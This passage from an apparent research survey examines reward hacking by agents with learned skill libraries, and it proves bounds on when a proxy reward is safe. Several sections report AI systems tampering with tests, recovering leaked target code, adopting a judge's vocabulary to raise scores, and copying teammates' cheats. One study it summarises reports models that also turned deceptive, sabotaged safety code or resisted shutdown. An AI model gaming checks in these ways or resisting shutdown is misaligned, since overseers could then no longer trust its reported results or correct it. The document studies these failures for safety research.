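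With the penalty in place, the researchers saw almost none of this behaviour. But they counted it using the same list of patterns as the penalty, so they would have missed any empty action not on the list. The stages were also parts of a plan for one task. Nobody has yet documented a similar exploit of a reward for reusable skills.

### Exploits that agents store and reuse

An exploit can do more damage if the agent saves it for reuse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, rather than the one user affected by a misleading answer. Suppose one attempt in 100 finds an exploit. Over 1,000 similar tasks, an agent with no memory would use it about ten times. An agent that saves the exploit after its first success and retrieves it on every later task could use it hundreds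 of times.

Wahi describes a production system that revised its own prompt to get better scores from a judge. One revision exploited the judge by adopting its preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. In a separate incident that was not an exploit, corrupted labels led the system to delete correct compliance rules, and its performance got worse.

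Written skills have an advantage over a model's weights, since people can read them, compare versions and restore an earlier one. But people can't always tell what a change will do by reading it, because one new line can alter the agent's behaviour on many kinds of input.

Exploits can easily enter a library that saves whatever works. SAGE saves any skill that runs without an error. A stricter rule would save only skills from successful runs, but success can come from an exploit. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models recovered copies of the target code that were accessible in the environment. On one set of coding tasks, they did this in 12 percent of all attempts and 43 percent of rewarded attempts, so a library built from every rewarded attempt would have drawn on many runs that contained an exploit. Dharna and colleagues distinguish hacks that come from a flawed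 reward from those that come from a loosely constrained environment. The exploits in *Maco-RL* are mainly of the second kind, and the developers dealt with them by removing the leaked files and protecting the tests.

Asking a language model to approve each run may not be enough either. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic graders on 450 hand-labelled runs from a simulated smartphone. Only 53 percent of the runs that a language model passed on its own were correct, compared with 99 percent for a grader that also checked every state-changing action against a reference solution. A skill library that relied on the first grader would have admitted nearly as many bad runs as good ones, though the comparison doesn't show that any agent had exploited the graders' mistakes.

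### How admission tests work

Some newer systems test a skill before they let an agent rely on it. He and Yang (2026), in *SkillCommit*, use repeated trials:

1. When the agent fails a task, a teacher model that knows the correct answer writes a short piece of advice. The system discards any advice that contains the answer.
2. The agent tries the same task again with the advice. If it succeeds, the system keeps the advice. If it fails, the teacher may revise the advice, up to a total of three attempts.
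3. The system looks for pieces of advice that also work on each other's tasks and rely on the same method.
4. A language model merges these into a broader skill. The agent then retries every task the skill came from, and the system accepts the skill only if all the retries succeed. If only some succeed, it may accept a narrower version after another trial.

These trials remove a lot of bad advice. On problems about basketball contracts, accuracy fell from 71 to 53 percent when He and Yang removed the check and revisions in the second step, and to 49 percent when they removed the final check. In one run, the system tried three times to extend a skill from five source tasks to six. Each version failed a retry, so the system kept the narrower skill.

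Repeated trials protect against luck much better than against a faulty grader. If a useless skill has a 30 percent chance of passing each trial, it has about a 0.2 percent chance of passing five independent trials. But a skill that exploits a flaw in the grader will pass all five if the flaw is present every time. SkillCommit's test problems have known answers that the agent can't see, which leaves little to exploit, but many real tasks have no answer key. He and Yang acknowledge that their trials cover only tasks the agent has already met, and warn, "Behavioral replay alone is not a security boundary."

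*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats each skill as a claim that experience can disprove. Each skill has instructions and a rubric, which lists when the skill applies and what observable behavior to expect from an agent that follows it. The system compares the rubric's assessment of each run with the actual outcome. A rubric that passes a failed run may be too loose, and one that fails a successful run may be too strict.

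A language model then proposes a revision, and the system tests the new rubric on stored runs. The revision must not increase how often the rubric disagrees with outcomes, increase the share of successful runs it rejects, or reduce its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes it passes and the share of failures it rejects). When Ma and colleagues removed this test, the system accepted 46 revisions, 9 of which made at least one of these measures worse, and the agent's success rate on household tasks fell from 95 to 75 percent.

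The test treats every successful outcome as a good one. Suppose the store holds ten runs of a skill: six legitimate successes, two successes that used an exploit, and two failures. The current rubric correctly rejects the exploit, and a proposed revision would accept it.

| | Current rubric | Looser rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the outcome | 20% | 0% |
| Rejects successful runs | 25% | 0% |
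| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 100% |

The looser rubric is better on all three measures, so it would pass. If the looser rubric were already in place, the test would reject a revision that ruled out the exploit. Skill-V also requires revisions to respect protected statements about what the skill is for, which might help, but only if those statements exclude the exploit. Ma and colleagues don't report a case like this one.

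New skills get a weaker test because Skill-V writes them after failures and lets the agent use them immediately, before they have a rubric. In one experiment, an agent that could add skills but never revise them succeeded on 69 percent of tasks, compared with 73 percent for an agent whose library never changed, so bad skills can evidently lower performance without any reward hacking.

### Whether hacking is a transferable skill

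An agent might learn to hack on one task and reuse the hack on another, as it does with useful skills. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *School of Reward Hacks*. They fine-tuned language models on about a thousand examples of low-stakes cheating, in which an answer exploits a weak grading method. The models then hacked in new settings. GPT-4.1, for instance, preferred graders who knew less and wrote reward functions that gave the highest possible reward. It also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid shutdown in tests unrelated to grading.

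That work trained models to imitate examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when a model learned to hack through reinforcement learning. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in coding environments the company had used in production. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave deceptively in other tests and sometimes sabotaged code for safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The effect on other tasks thus depended partly on how the training presented the cheating.

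Agents can also learn to hack from another agent's examples, without any change to their own weights. In the Meta study that defined confirmed hacks, Hu and colleagues trained small open-weight models until they learned to tamper with their tests. They then gave other agents some of the resulting programs as examples from different tasks, which resembles giving them a skill library that contains exploits. With ten examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 85 percent of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76 percent. GPT-5.5 and most of the open-weight models stayed below 1 percent. A low rate may mean that a model declined to use the trick or that it couldn't work out how.

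Hu and colleagues also asked when hacks spread along a chain of agents, each of which learns from programs that the previous one got past the tests. When hacks are rare, their share grows or shrinks at each link by a factor of about

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of example programs, $\theta_1$ is the chance that an agent hacks after seeing one hacked program among them, and $u_0$ is the agent's success rate when it has seen no hacked programs. If $k$ is 5 and $\theta_1$ is 0.15, hacks spread in an agent that solves half its tasks, where $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5, but die out in one that solves 90 percent, where $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.83, because its honest programs dilute the hacked ones. In this model, capability therefore helps stop hacks from spreading unless it also makes the agent more willing or better able to copy them. In the experiments, honest programs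 generally diluted the hacks on the full set of tasks, but hacks persisted in several chains on hard tasks.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that shared a record of their work. Each programming problem had a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the record marked as accepted, 94 percent did. They wrote their own code to cheat, so they took the idea from the teammate.

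The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation but carried over only weakly through written notes. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. This is mildly reassuring for libraries that store advice, but libraries that store code or detailed plans look riskier, since both spread hacks in the Meta study.

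Marking an exploit as bad may not be enough to stop agents from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that saw them in the record then cheated. A library should therefore hide rejected skills from its agents, even if it keeps them for people to audit. The results vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

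When Hu and colleagues had agents check their own programs before delivering them, every model hacked less, but most still hacked sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some legitimate solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed the original tests, so a reviewer for a skill library should probably judge a skill without knowing its score.

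### The comparison nobody has made

No published study measures how often agents hack with and without learned skills on the same tasks. The gridworld experiments on focused skills compared kinds of skills only with each other. SAGE's test with an empty library and SkillEvolBench's tasks with shortcuts compared agents with and without skills, but both measured success, which doesn't show how often agents hacked because an agent can fail without hacking.

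The Kitchen experiment by Qian and colleagues is close in another way, because it compared two-level rewards with single-level ones on the same task. Far more of the agents with two-level rewards followed the instructions. But the designers supplied the skills. Also, an agent that chops vegetables in the wrong order because of a coding error in its reward isn't necessarily reward hacking.

The methods for a proper comparison already exist. Researchers could run the same trained agent with its own library, with that library stripped of every exploit, and with an empty one, on tasks that offer both a shortcut and a legitimate solution. They could count confirmed hacks by the standard from the Meta study. A library of legitimate solutions might lower the count by making the shortcut unnecessary, while a library built from every rewarded run might raise it.

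## Whether limiting an agent to its skills can make a proxy reward safe

Even without that comparison, we can learn something from theory about whether skills prevent hacking. A proxy reward can be hacked if the agent can switch from one policy to another and gain proxy reward while losing true reward. An agent that can act only through its skills has fewer policies to switch between, which might be enough to make a flawed proxy safe.

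### What makes a proxy unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

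Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on that set. They can be unhackable even if the proxy assigns equal value to two policies that differ in true reward.

Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. Each room could be a separate skill. The owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally, at 1 point each, but the proxy leaves out one or two of them:

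| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because switching from the upper row to the lower one raises it from 0 to 1 while the true return falls from 2 to 1. The other proxy is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. Any switch that raises it gains at least one point from the attic and bedroom, and the robot can lose at most one point in the kitchen.

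Giving every room the same reward can also be harmless or harmful, depending on the rooms' true values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, although the result is worth half a point less to the owner.

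Two kinds of unhackable reward pair are uninteresting. The rewards may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or one may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. A trivial proxy can't mislead the agent, but the agent can't learn anything from it. A designer would like a proxy between these extremes that is simpler than the true reward, still useful, and safe to maximise.

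### Why random mixing rules out most proxies

The main theorem says that no such proxy exists if the agent can follow any policy at all. The reason lies in visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

If a policy takes a certain action in a certain state on its first and third steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the count is $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action in that state, and adding up the results, gives the expected return:

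$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

The return is therefore linear in the visit counts. If an agent tosses a coin and follows one policy on heads and another on tails, its visit counts are the average of the two policies' visit counts, and its return is the average of their returns, for any reward function.

Skalse and colleagues use this to show how including policies that remember a coin toss affects a proxy. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on the set of all policies, including these, and that neither reward is trivial.

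1. Some policy must be best on both rewards. Otherwise, switching from the best policy on the true reward to the best one on the proxy would be a hack. For the same reason, some policy is worst on both.
2. Rescale each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin between these two policies scores 0.5 on both.
3. Now take any other policy, and suppose it scores 0.6 on the true reward but 0.4 on the proxy. Switching from this policy to the coin toss raises the proxy to 0.5 and lowers the true return to 0.5, which is a hack.
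4. If the scores were the other way round, switching from the coin toss to the policy would be a hack. A weighted coin catches any other mismatch, so every policy must have the same score on both rewards. The rewards are then equivalent.

An agent without memory can't toss a coin once and stick to the result, but it can produce the same visit counts as an agent that does. Suppose it starts in the middle of a hallway. If it tosses a coin at every step, it wanders back and forth. If it tosses the coin only in the starting cell and walks away from the middle in every other cell, its visit counts match those of an agent that picks an end at random and walks to it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) state more generally that the visit counts of memoryless policies fill all the space between those of the deterministic ones, so mixing the counts of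 two memoryless policies always gives the counts of another.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds on much smaller sets of policies, as long as the set contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each of two actions, the true reward gives 1 point only for the first, and a third action earns nothing under either. A small change to the policy might lower the counts of the first and third actions by 0.01 each and raise the count of the second by 0.02. The proxy return then rises by 0.01 and the true return falls by 0.01. If two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently, a harmful change like this exists near any policy in the open set.

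A designer therefore can't avoid this problem by considering only policies with near-optimal return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets.

### How much the definition asks

A proxy reward can count as hackable even when hacking is unlikely in practice, because the definition considers every pair of policies, including ones that no agent would ever find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would still make the dishwashing proxy hackable, since switching to a policy that only washes the dishes would raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

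In a test closer to what happens in training, Karwowski and colleagues generated random environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true return rose to a peak and then fell. Most experiments showed no such fall, even though most of the proxies would count as hackable on the set of all policies, since few of them can have been exactly equivalent to the true reward.

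Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Under their definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if maximising it gives a lower true return than the reference policy does. The strict definition is still useful for agents with skills, because a proxy that is unhackable under it is safe no matter how the agent searches or how capable it becomes.

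### A finite set of policies

The impossibility result depends on a continuous range of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

Suppose the robot can clean exactly one room, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points. We start with a proxy identical to the true reward and gradually raise the value it gives the attic. At 1.5, the attic ties with the bedroom. The proxy no longer distinguishes the two rooms, but it hasn't reversed any ranking, so it is unhackable. At 1.6, it would rank the attic above the bedroom and become hackable. The general proof similarly turns the true reward gradually into its opposite, which would reverse every ranking, and stops at the first tie.

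The published theorem requires only two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about agents that plan with a flawed model of their environment, shows that two are not enough. If the robot can clean only the attic or the bedroom, raising the proxy reward for the attic to 1.5 makes the two policies tie, so the proxy becomes trivial. With two policies, every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so any two such rewards either give the same ranking or form a hackable pair.

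Adding a policy that tosses a coin to choose between the attic and the bedroom doesn't help. Its return is always halfway between those of the other two policies, so whenever those two are equal, all three are. The corrected theorem therefore requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. The 2026 paper calls the correction minor, and a set of skills that do several different things should easily meet the condition.

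### Treating skills as actions

These theorems are about policies in general. The rest of this section applies them to skills, which is an inference from the theorems and not a published result.

Suppose the environment has finitely many states, the agent has $K$ fixed skills, and a deterministic controller picks the next skill based only on the current state. If the controller may have to choose in $n$ of those states, there are at most $K^n$ such controllers. This number is finite but can be very large, about $10^{120}$ for 16 skills and 100 states.

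Each controller produces one way of behaving. As Sutton and colleagues point out, this is usually not a memoryless policy, because two skills may take different actions in the same state, and the agent has to remember which one is running. The proof for finite sets still applies, since it requires only a finite list of visit counts. So if the agent is confined to its skills, and the visit counts don't all lie on one line, the true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it.

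The set of possible controllers can be finite even if the skills and the environment behave randomly. It also stays finite if the controller explores at a fixed rate, such as one random choice in ten, because its behaviour still depends only on which skill it otherwise prefers in each state. The set becomes infinite when the controller can freely set its probability of choosing each skill, as it can with learning methods that adjust these probabilities a little at a time.

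To see whether the impossibility then returns, treat each skill as an action in a new decision process. Skills take varying amounts of time, so the theorem for ordinary actions doesn't apply directly. But the return is still linear. Let $F(s,o)$ be the discounted number of times the controller chooses skill $o$ in state $s$, with each choice discounted according to the time at which it is made. Let $r_s^o$ be the expected discounted reward that the agent collects while that skill runs. Then

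$$J = \sum_{s,o} r_s^o\, F(s,o).$$

The coin-toss argument needs only two things: a linear return, and the ability to mix any two controllers. A controller with memory can toss a coin at the start. One without memory can produce the same counts by choosing each skill in each state with probability

$$\mu(o \mid s) = \frac{F(s,o)}{\sum_{o'} F(s,o')},$$

where $F$ is the average of the two controllers' counts. This works because the counts obey a conservation rule, in which the discounted number of choices made in a state equals the discounted number of times the agent starts there or finishes a skill there. If two sets of counts obey the rule, so does their average.

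So the impossibility returns, as the cleaning robot shows. The proxy that counted the attic and bedroom was unhackable when the robot could only choose definite sets of rooms. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Switching from cleaning the kitchen to this policy raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

But the result that returns is weaker than the original. If neither reward is trivial, the proxy has to rank policies exactly as the true reward does only among those the controller can build from its skills. The two rewards may disagree completely about trampling plants if nothing the controller can do tramples a plant. If the controller can also choose single actions, it can again follow every ordinary policy, and the proxy has to rank all of them as the true reward does.

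### Why existence is weak comfort

For a deterministic controller, the finite theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is unhackable. The proof constructs its proxy by slightly changing the true reward, so a designer who could do the same would already have the true reward and wouldn't need a proxy. In a later summary of the work, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse calls the result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice".

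A designer who writes a proxy independently has many chances to get it wrong. Even the 4,096 plans open to a ForageWorld controller form about 8.4 million pairs, and the proxy is unhackable only if it doesn't reverse the true ranking of any pair. Confining the agent to its skills makes checking easier, because people can watch 16 skills but not every possible policy. However, two skills that look fine separately may do damage in combination.

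A designer also cannot freely choose which distinctions between policies to ignore. Skalse and colleagues found that in an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, any reward that gave three of the policies the same return had to give the fourth that return too. A reward that ignored the differences among three policies therefore could not distinguish between any of the four.

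They also found that a proxy can safely drop more distinctions between the available policies when those policies are less diverse, as measured by their visit counts. There seems to be a trade-off between safety and capability here. Skill discovery is valuable because it gives an agent varied behaviour, but the proxy has to rank each new kind of behaviour correctly.

### Which skills make the rewards agree

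Focused skills can avoid this conflict because they can be as varied as the designer likes, provided they vary only in things the proxy ranks correctly.

Suppose an agent runs one skill in a garden. Both rewards give 1 point for each berry it collects. The true reward also takes away 3 points if it tramples a plant, which the proxy ignores. There are four possible skills:

| Skill | Proxy return | True return |
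|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch one berry, going round the plant | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch one berry, trampling the plant | 1 | −2 |
| Fetch two berries, trampling the plant | 2 | −1 |

Whether the proxy is safe depends on which of these skills the agent has:

| Skills available | Result |
|---|---|
| Wait, careful fetch, two-berry trample | Hackable: moving from the careful fetch to the trample raises the proxy from 1 to 2 and lowers the true return from 1 to −1 |
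| Wait, two-berry trample | Hackable: moving from waiting to the trample raises the proxy from 0 to 2 and lowers the true return from 0 to −1 |
| Wait, careful fetch | Equivalent |
| One-berry trample, two-berry trample | Equivalent |

Limiting the agent is clearly not enough by itself to make the proxy safe. The agent that can only wait or do the two-berry trample has fewer options than the agent that can also fetch carefully, but the proxy is just as hackable.

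If the agent can only wait or use the careful fetch, the proxy and true rewards agree because neither skill touches the plant. The same reasoning applies to long tasks. Suppose the proxy agrees with the true reward whenever the variables it omits keep their starting values. If no skill ever changes those variables, no sequence of skills can either. Every controller, including one that chooses skills at random, then earns the same return under both rewards, so a controller that maximises the proxy also does as well on the true reward as its skills allow.

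This probably explains much of what Colaço Carr and colleagues saw in ForageWorld. If no skill ever trampled a plant, the two rewards would be equivalent there, however much the controller learned. The condition fails in MudWorld because the agent can't avoid all the mud, so it was safe only because the true reward allowed a little. The boat race would have needed a different restriction, such as leaving out any skill for circling the lagoon.

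The condition is also stricter than the definition of a focused skill, which lets a skill change other variables if it later restores them. Here the omitted variables have to stay unchanged throughout, because the true reward may depend on every step.

Real skills will also sometimes fail. In the gridworlds, an agent passing close to a plant could slip and trample it. Suppose a slow, safe route to a berry has a return of 1.00 on both rewards. A quicker route has a proxy return of 1.01 and a 1 percent chance of trampling the plant, which makes its true return $1.01 - 0.03 = 0.98$. The pair of rewards is now hackable, but the agent loses only 0.02 in true return by switching to the quicker route. The strict definition doesn't distinguish small losses from large ones, so when skills are imperfect, we also need a bound on how much true return the agent can lose.

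The garden agent with two trampling skills has the opposite problem. Its proxy is unhackable, since both rewards rank two berries above one, but the agent destroys the plant every time. DUSDi's penalty permits skills like these, which all do the same damage. Unhackability depends only on how the rewards rank the available policies against each other, so a proxy can be unhackable even when all of those policies are bad.

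Comparing the skills with something outside the set would reveal it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose measuring an agent against a baseline value, the true return if nobody deploys an agent. In the garden that value is 0, and both trampling skills fall below it. They add that an agent that falls below the baseline is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, and give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. A designer who wanted to rely on a set of skills would therefore have to check both that the proxy ranks the resulting policies correctly and that the agent can beat the baseline with those skills.

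## What a guarantee of both gains would require

A guarantee for skills that sometimes slip has to limit how much true return the agent can lose. It also has to cover capability. A theorem that captured the conjecture of Colaço Carr and colleagues might have two parts:

1. Given the same total amount of training, including the time it takes to learn the skills, an agent with skills earns at least as much true reward as an agent without them.
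2. There is a small margin, known in advance, such that whenever the agent's proxy return rises by more than the margin, its true return rises too.

This guarantee is still a target. No proof of it seems to have appeared by late 2026, and the closest published theorems each cover only one part. The margin allows small losses, which the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues rules out.

Even useless skills could satisfy the first part, because an agent without skills might hack its reward so badly that an agent with useless skills does better by doing nothing. A full theorem should therefore also require the skills to help when both agents train on the true reward.

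### A bound on hidden damage

The safety part is the easier one, at least for a proxy that merely leaves something out. Call a state variable protected if changing it does harm that the proxy ignores, as with the plants in ForageWorld. Suppose the true return is the proxy return minus a cost $c$ for each protected variable that differs between the start and the end of the episode:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - c\,D(\pi).$$

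Here $D(\pi)$ is the expected number of such variables under policy $\pi$. Suppose also that the controller can act only through its skills and runs at most $k$ of them per episode. Finally, suppose that every skill, from every state where it can start, changes at most $e$ protected variables on average. A bound then follows in three steps:

1. If a variable differs between the start and the end of the episode, it must have changed during at least one skill. The total number of changed variables is therefore no more than the sum of the numbers for each skill run.
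2. Each run changes at most $e$ variables on average, whatever happened before it, so $k$ runs change at most $ke$.
3. Each changed variable costs $c$, so the proxy return exceeds the true return by at most $cke$.

Now suppose the controller switches from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$. The true return of $\pi$ is no higher than its proxy return, and the true return of $\pi'$ is at most $cke$ below its proxy return. Hence

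$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi') - J_{\text{true}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - cke.$$

Any proxy gain larger than $cke$ is therefore a true gain. A controller that finds the best proxy policy also comes within $cke$ of the best true return that its skills allow.

For example, suppose each plant is worth 0.5, the controller runs six skills, and one in 50 skill runs destroys a plant. Then $c = 0.5$, $k = 6$ and $e = 0.02$, and the bound is 0.06. An agent that destroys all three plants loses 1.5, which is 25 times the bound. If that agent has a proxy return of 1, its true return is −0.5. A careful agent with a proxy return of only 0.8 has a true return of at least 0.74.

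The bound grows with the number of skill runs. Six runs in a 60-step episode means skills last ten steps on average. If every skill lasted one step, there could be 60 runs, and the bound would be 0.6. At 150 runs it would reach 1.5, the total value of the plants, and would no longer be useful.

ForageWorld's actual reward is all or nothing, since success counts only if every plant survives. The same argument works with $c = 1$, because the chance of destroying at least one plant can't exceed the expected number destroyed. With the same $k$ and $e$, the two returns would differ by at most 0.12.

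The argument fails in MudWorld, where some mud is unavoidable. Suppose the treasure skill dirties two cells on average, and no skill dirties more. After three skills, the expected number of muddy cells is at most six. The agent fails the true task at five muddy cells, so this bound doesn't rule out failure. Something more specific about those skills must explain their good results.

Colaço Carr and colleagues count each skill's side effects, and this count is close to $e$. If no skill targets a protected variable, $e$ is at most the largest count across all skills and start states.

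The training penalty also gives an estimate. Destroying $m$ of the three plants adds a penalty of at least $\lambda\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ is at most $\sqrt{3}/\lambda$ times the penalty. With $\lambda = 10$, a skill whose penalty averages 0.1 destroys an average of at most 0.017 plants per run. The paper shows sampled paths for its skills but gives no damage rates, so the value of $e$ in the experiments is unknown.

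### How the bound can fail

The bound depends on five assumptions, and violating any one of them can make it useless. The table uses the same numbers as the example above.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is among the state variables | The list leaves out a glass bowl, and a skill breaks it | A hidden loss of 0.5, although the measured $e$ is still 0.02 |
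| No skill targets a protected variable | One skill learns to destroy a plant | $e$ rises to 1 and the bound to 3, more than all the plants are worth |
| The controller has no primitive actions | The agent steps straight onto a plant | One step has an $e$ of about 0.9, and there may be 60 steps |
| Skills stay careful in new states | A skill tramples a plant from 2 percent of its start states, and the controller uses those | $e$ looks like 0.02 in training but is 1 in use |
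| The proxy errs only by omission | The proxy pays 0.2 too much for each of ten extra berries | A hidden loss of 2 with every plant intact |

The fourth assumption is the hardest to check. In the published algorithm for focused VIC, each training episode begins in a state drawn from the environment's initial distribution, but a controller starts most of its skills wherever the previous one ended. If it starts skills in some states up to 20 times as often as training did, average damage could be 20 times as high, and the bound would rise from 0.06 to 1.2. If trampling a plant opens a shorter route, the controller can also earn more proxy reward by starting skills in states where they trample plants.

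A designer could respond by letting each skill start only in states from which it did no damage in tests. If a skill completes $n$ test runs from one state without damage, its chance of doing damage there is below about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the chance is below 0.02 takes about 150 runs. Testing 16 skills from 100 start states each would therefore take 240,000 runs, which would take little time in a gridworld but a very long time on a robot.

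The tests must also match how the controller uses the skills. If the controller is allowed to interrupt them, which Liu and Jing found can raise returns, $e$ must also cover unfinished skills. A controller that plans with a learned model of its skills may exploit errors in that model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that suitable finite sets of policies have unhackable proxies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no equivalent guarantee for errors in a model.

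The bound counts only damage that remains at the end of an episode. If the true reward instead fell by $c$ for every step on which a plant is broken, breaking a plant at the start of a 60-step episode would reduce the reward by up to 60 times as much, and the bound would rise from 0.06 to 3.6. For harm that a skill can undo, such as unplugging a hospital monitor, $e$ would also have to include temporary changes.

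The last assumption rules out many familiar exploits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls a proxy "overly optimistic" if it never gives a step less reward than the true reward does. It argues that proxies of this general kind cover most known examples of reward hacking, including a racing agent that loops through checkpoints. The bound also requires the excess reward to come entirely from changes to protected variables, whereas the looping agent's excess comes from the checkpoints.

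A proxy can also be too pessimistic. Breaking a water vat is good if someone is trapped inside, so an agent that breaks it may have a higher true return than proxy return. Each policy built from careful skills would still have a true return within $cke$ of its proxy return, but one policy's proxy return would have to exceed another's by more than $2cke$ to guarantee a higher true return. The bound could no longer be used to compare these policies with an agent that uses single moves, because that agent might rescue many more people.

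These assumptions contain a lot of information about what the designer wants, so the bound avoids the pessimistic conclusion of Marklund and colleagues. Their information requirement depends on the assumption that what an agent can attain is unrelated to what the designer values.

### Adding the capability part

A bound on damage doesn't show that an agent with skills achieves anything. Three more quantities are needed, all measured in proxy return at the end of training:

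- $x$ is the loss from having only the skills: the best return of any policy, minus the best return that a controller can get with those skills.
- $g_{\text{skills}}$ is how far the trained controller falls short of the best return that its skills allow.
- $g_{\text{single}}$ is how far an agent that chooses single moves falls short of the best return of any policy.

If the single-move agent changes $D_{\text{single}}$ protected variables on average, the agent with skills earns at least as much true reward whenever

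$$x + g_{\text{skills}} + cke \;\le\; g_{\text{single}} + c\,D_{\text{single}}.$$

The left side is the most return the agent can lose by using skills, and the right side is what the other agent loses through incomplete learning and damage. Suppose the agent with skills loses 0.10 from lost options, 0.05 from incomplete learning, and at most 0.06 from damage, for a total of at most 0.21. If the single-move agent destroys three plants, it loses at least 1.5, well above 0.21, so the skills raise the return. If it does no damage, the skills are guaranteed to raise the return only if the single-move agent is still at least 0.21 short of the best return when training ends. With unlimited training that shortfall should disappear, leaving safety as the only reason to use the skills.

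The inequality also applies to tasks that require some damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. If no skill breaks eggs, $x$ is large, and the agent's caution is a net benefit only if the unbroken eggs are worth more than the omelette.

### When skills can express a good policy

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives conditions under which $x$ is small. Its simplified model divides the environment into blocks, such as the rooms of a house, and treats each block as a single state. For every move in the model, say from the hall to the kitchen, there must be a skill in the real environment that is almost as likely to arrive, takes about as long and collects about as much reward on the way. The model must also be optimistic, meaning that it never undervalues what a skill could do.

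If an agent makes the best plan in the simplified model and carries it out with these skills, its return is within

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\alpha + \frac{\beta B}{1-\bar\gamma}\right)$$

of the best return of any policy. Here $\alpha$ is the allowed shortfall in reward, $\beta$ is the allowed shortfall in the discounted chance of arriving in the right block, and $B$ is the number of blocks. The discount factors are $\gamma$ in the real environment and $\bar\gamma$ in the simplified model.

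If the skills match the model perfectly, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero and there is no loss. The guarantee weakens quickly as the mismatch grows. For example, suppose there are four rooms, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\bar\gamma = 0.8$ and no shortfall in reward. If the discounted chance of arriving is two percentage points too low, $\beta$ is 0.001 on the paper's scale, and the formula allows a loss of 8 out of a highest possible return of 20. The actual loss may be much smaller, but a theorem that relied on this bound would require very reliable skills.

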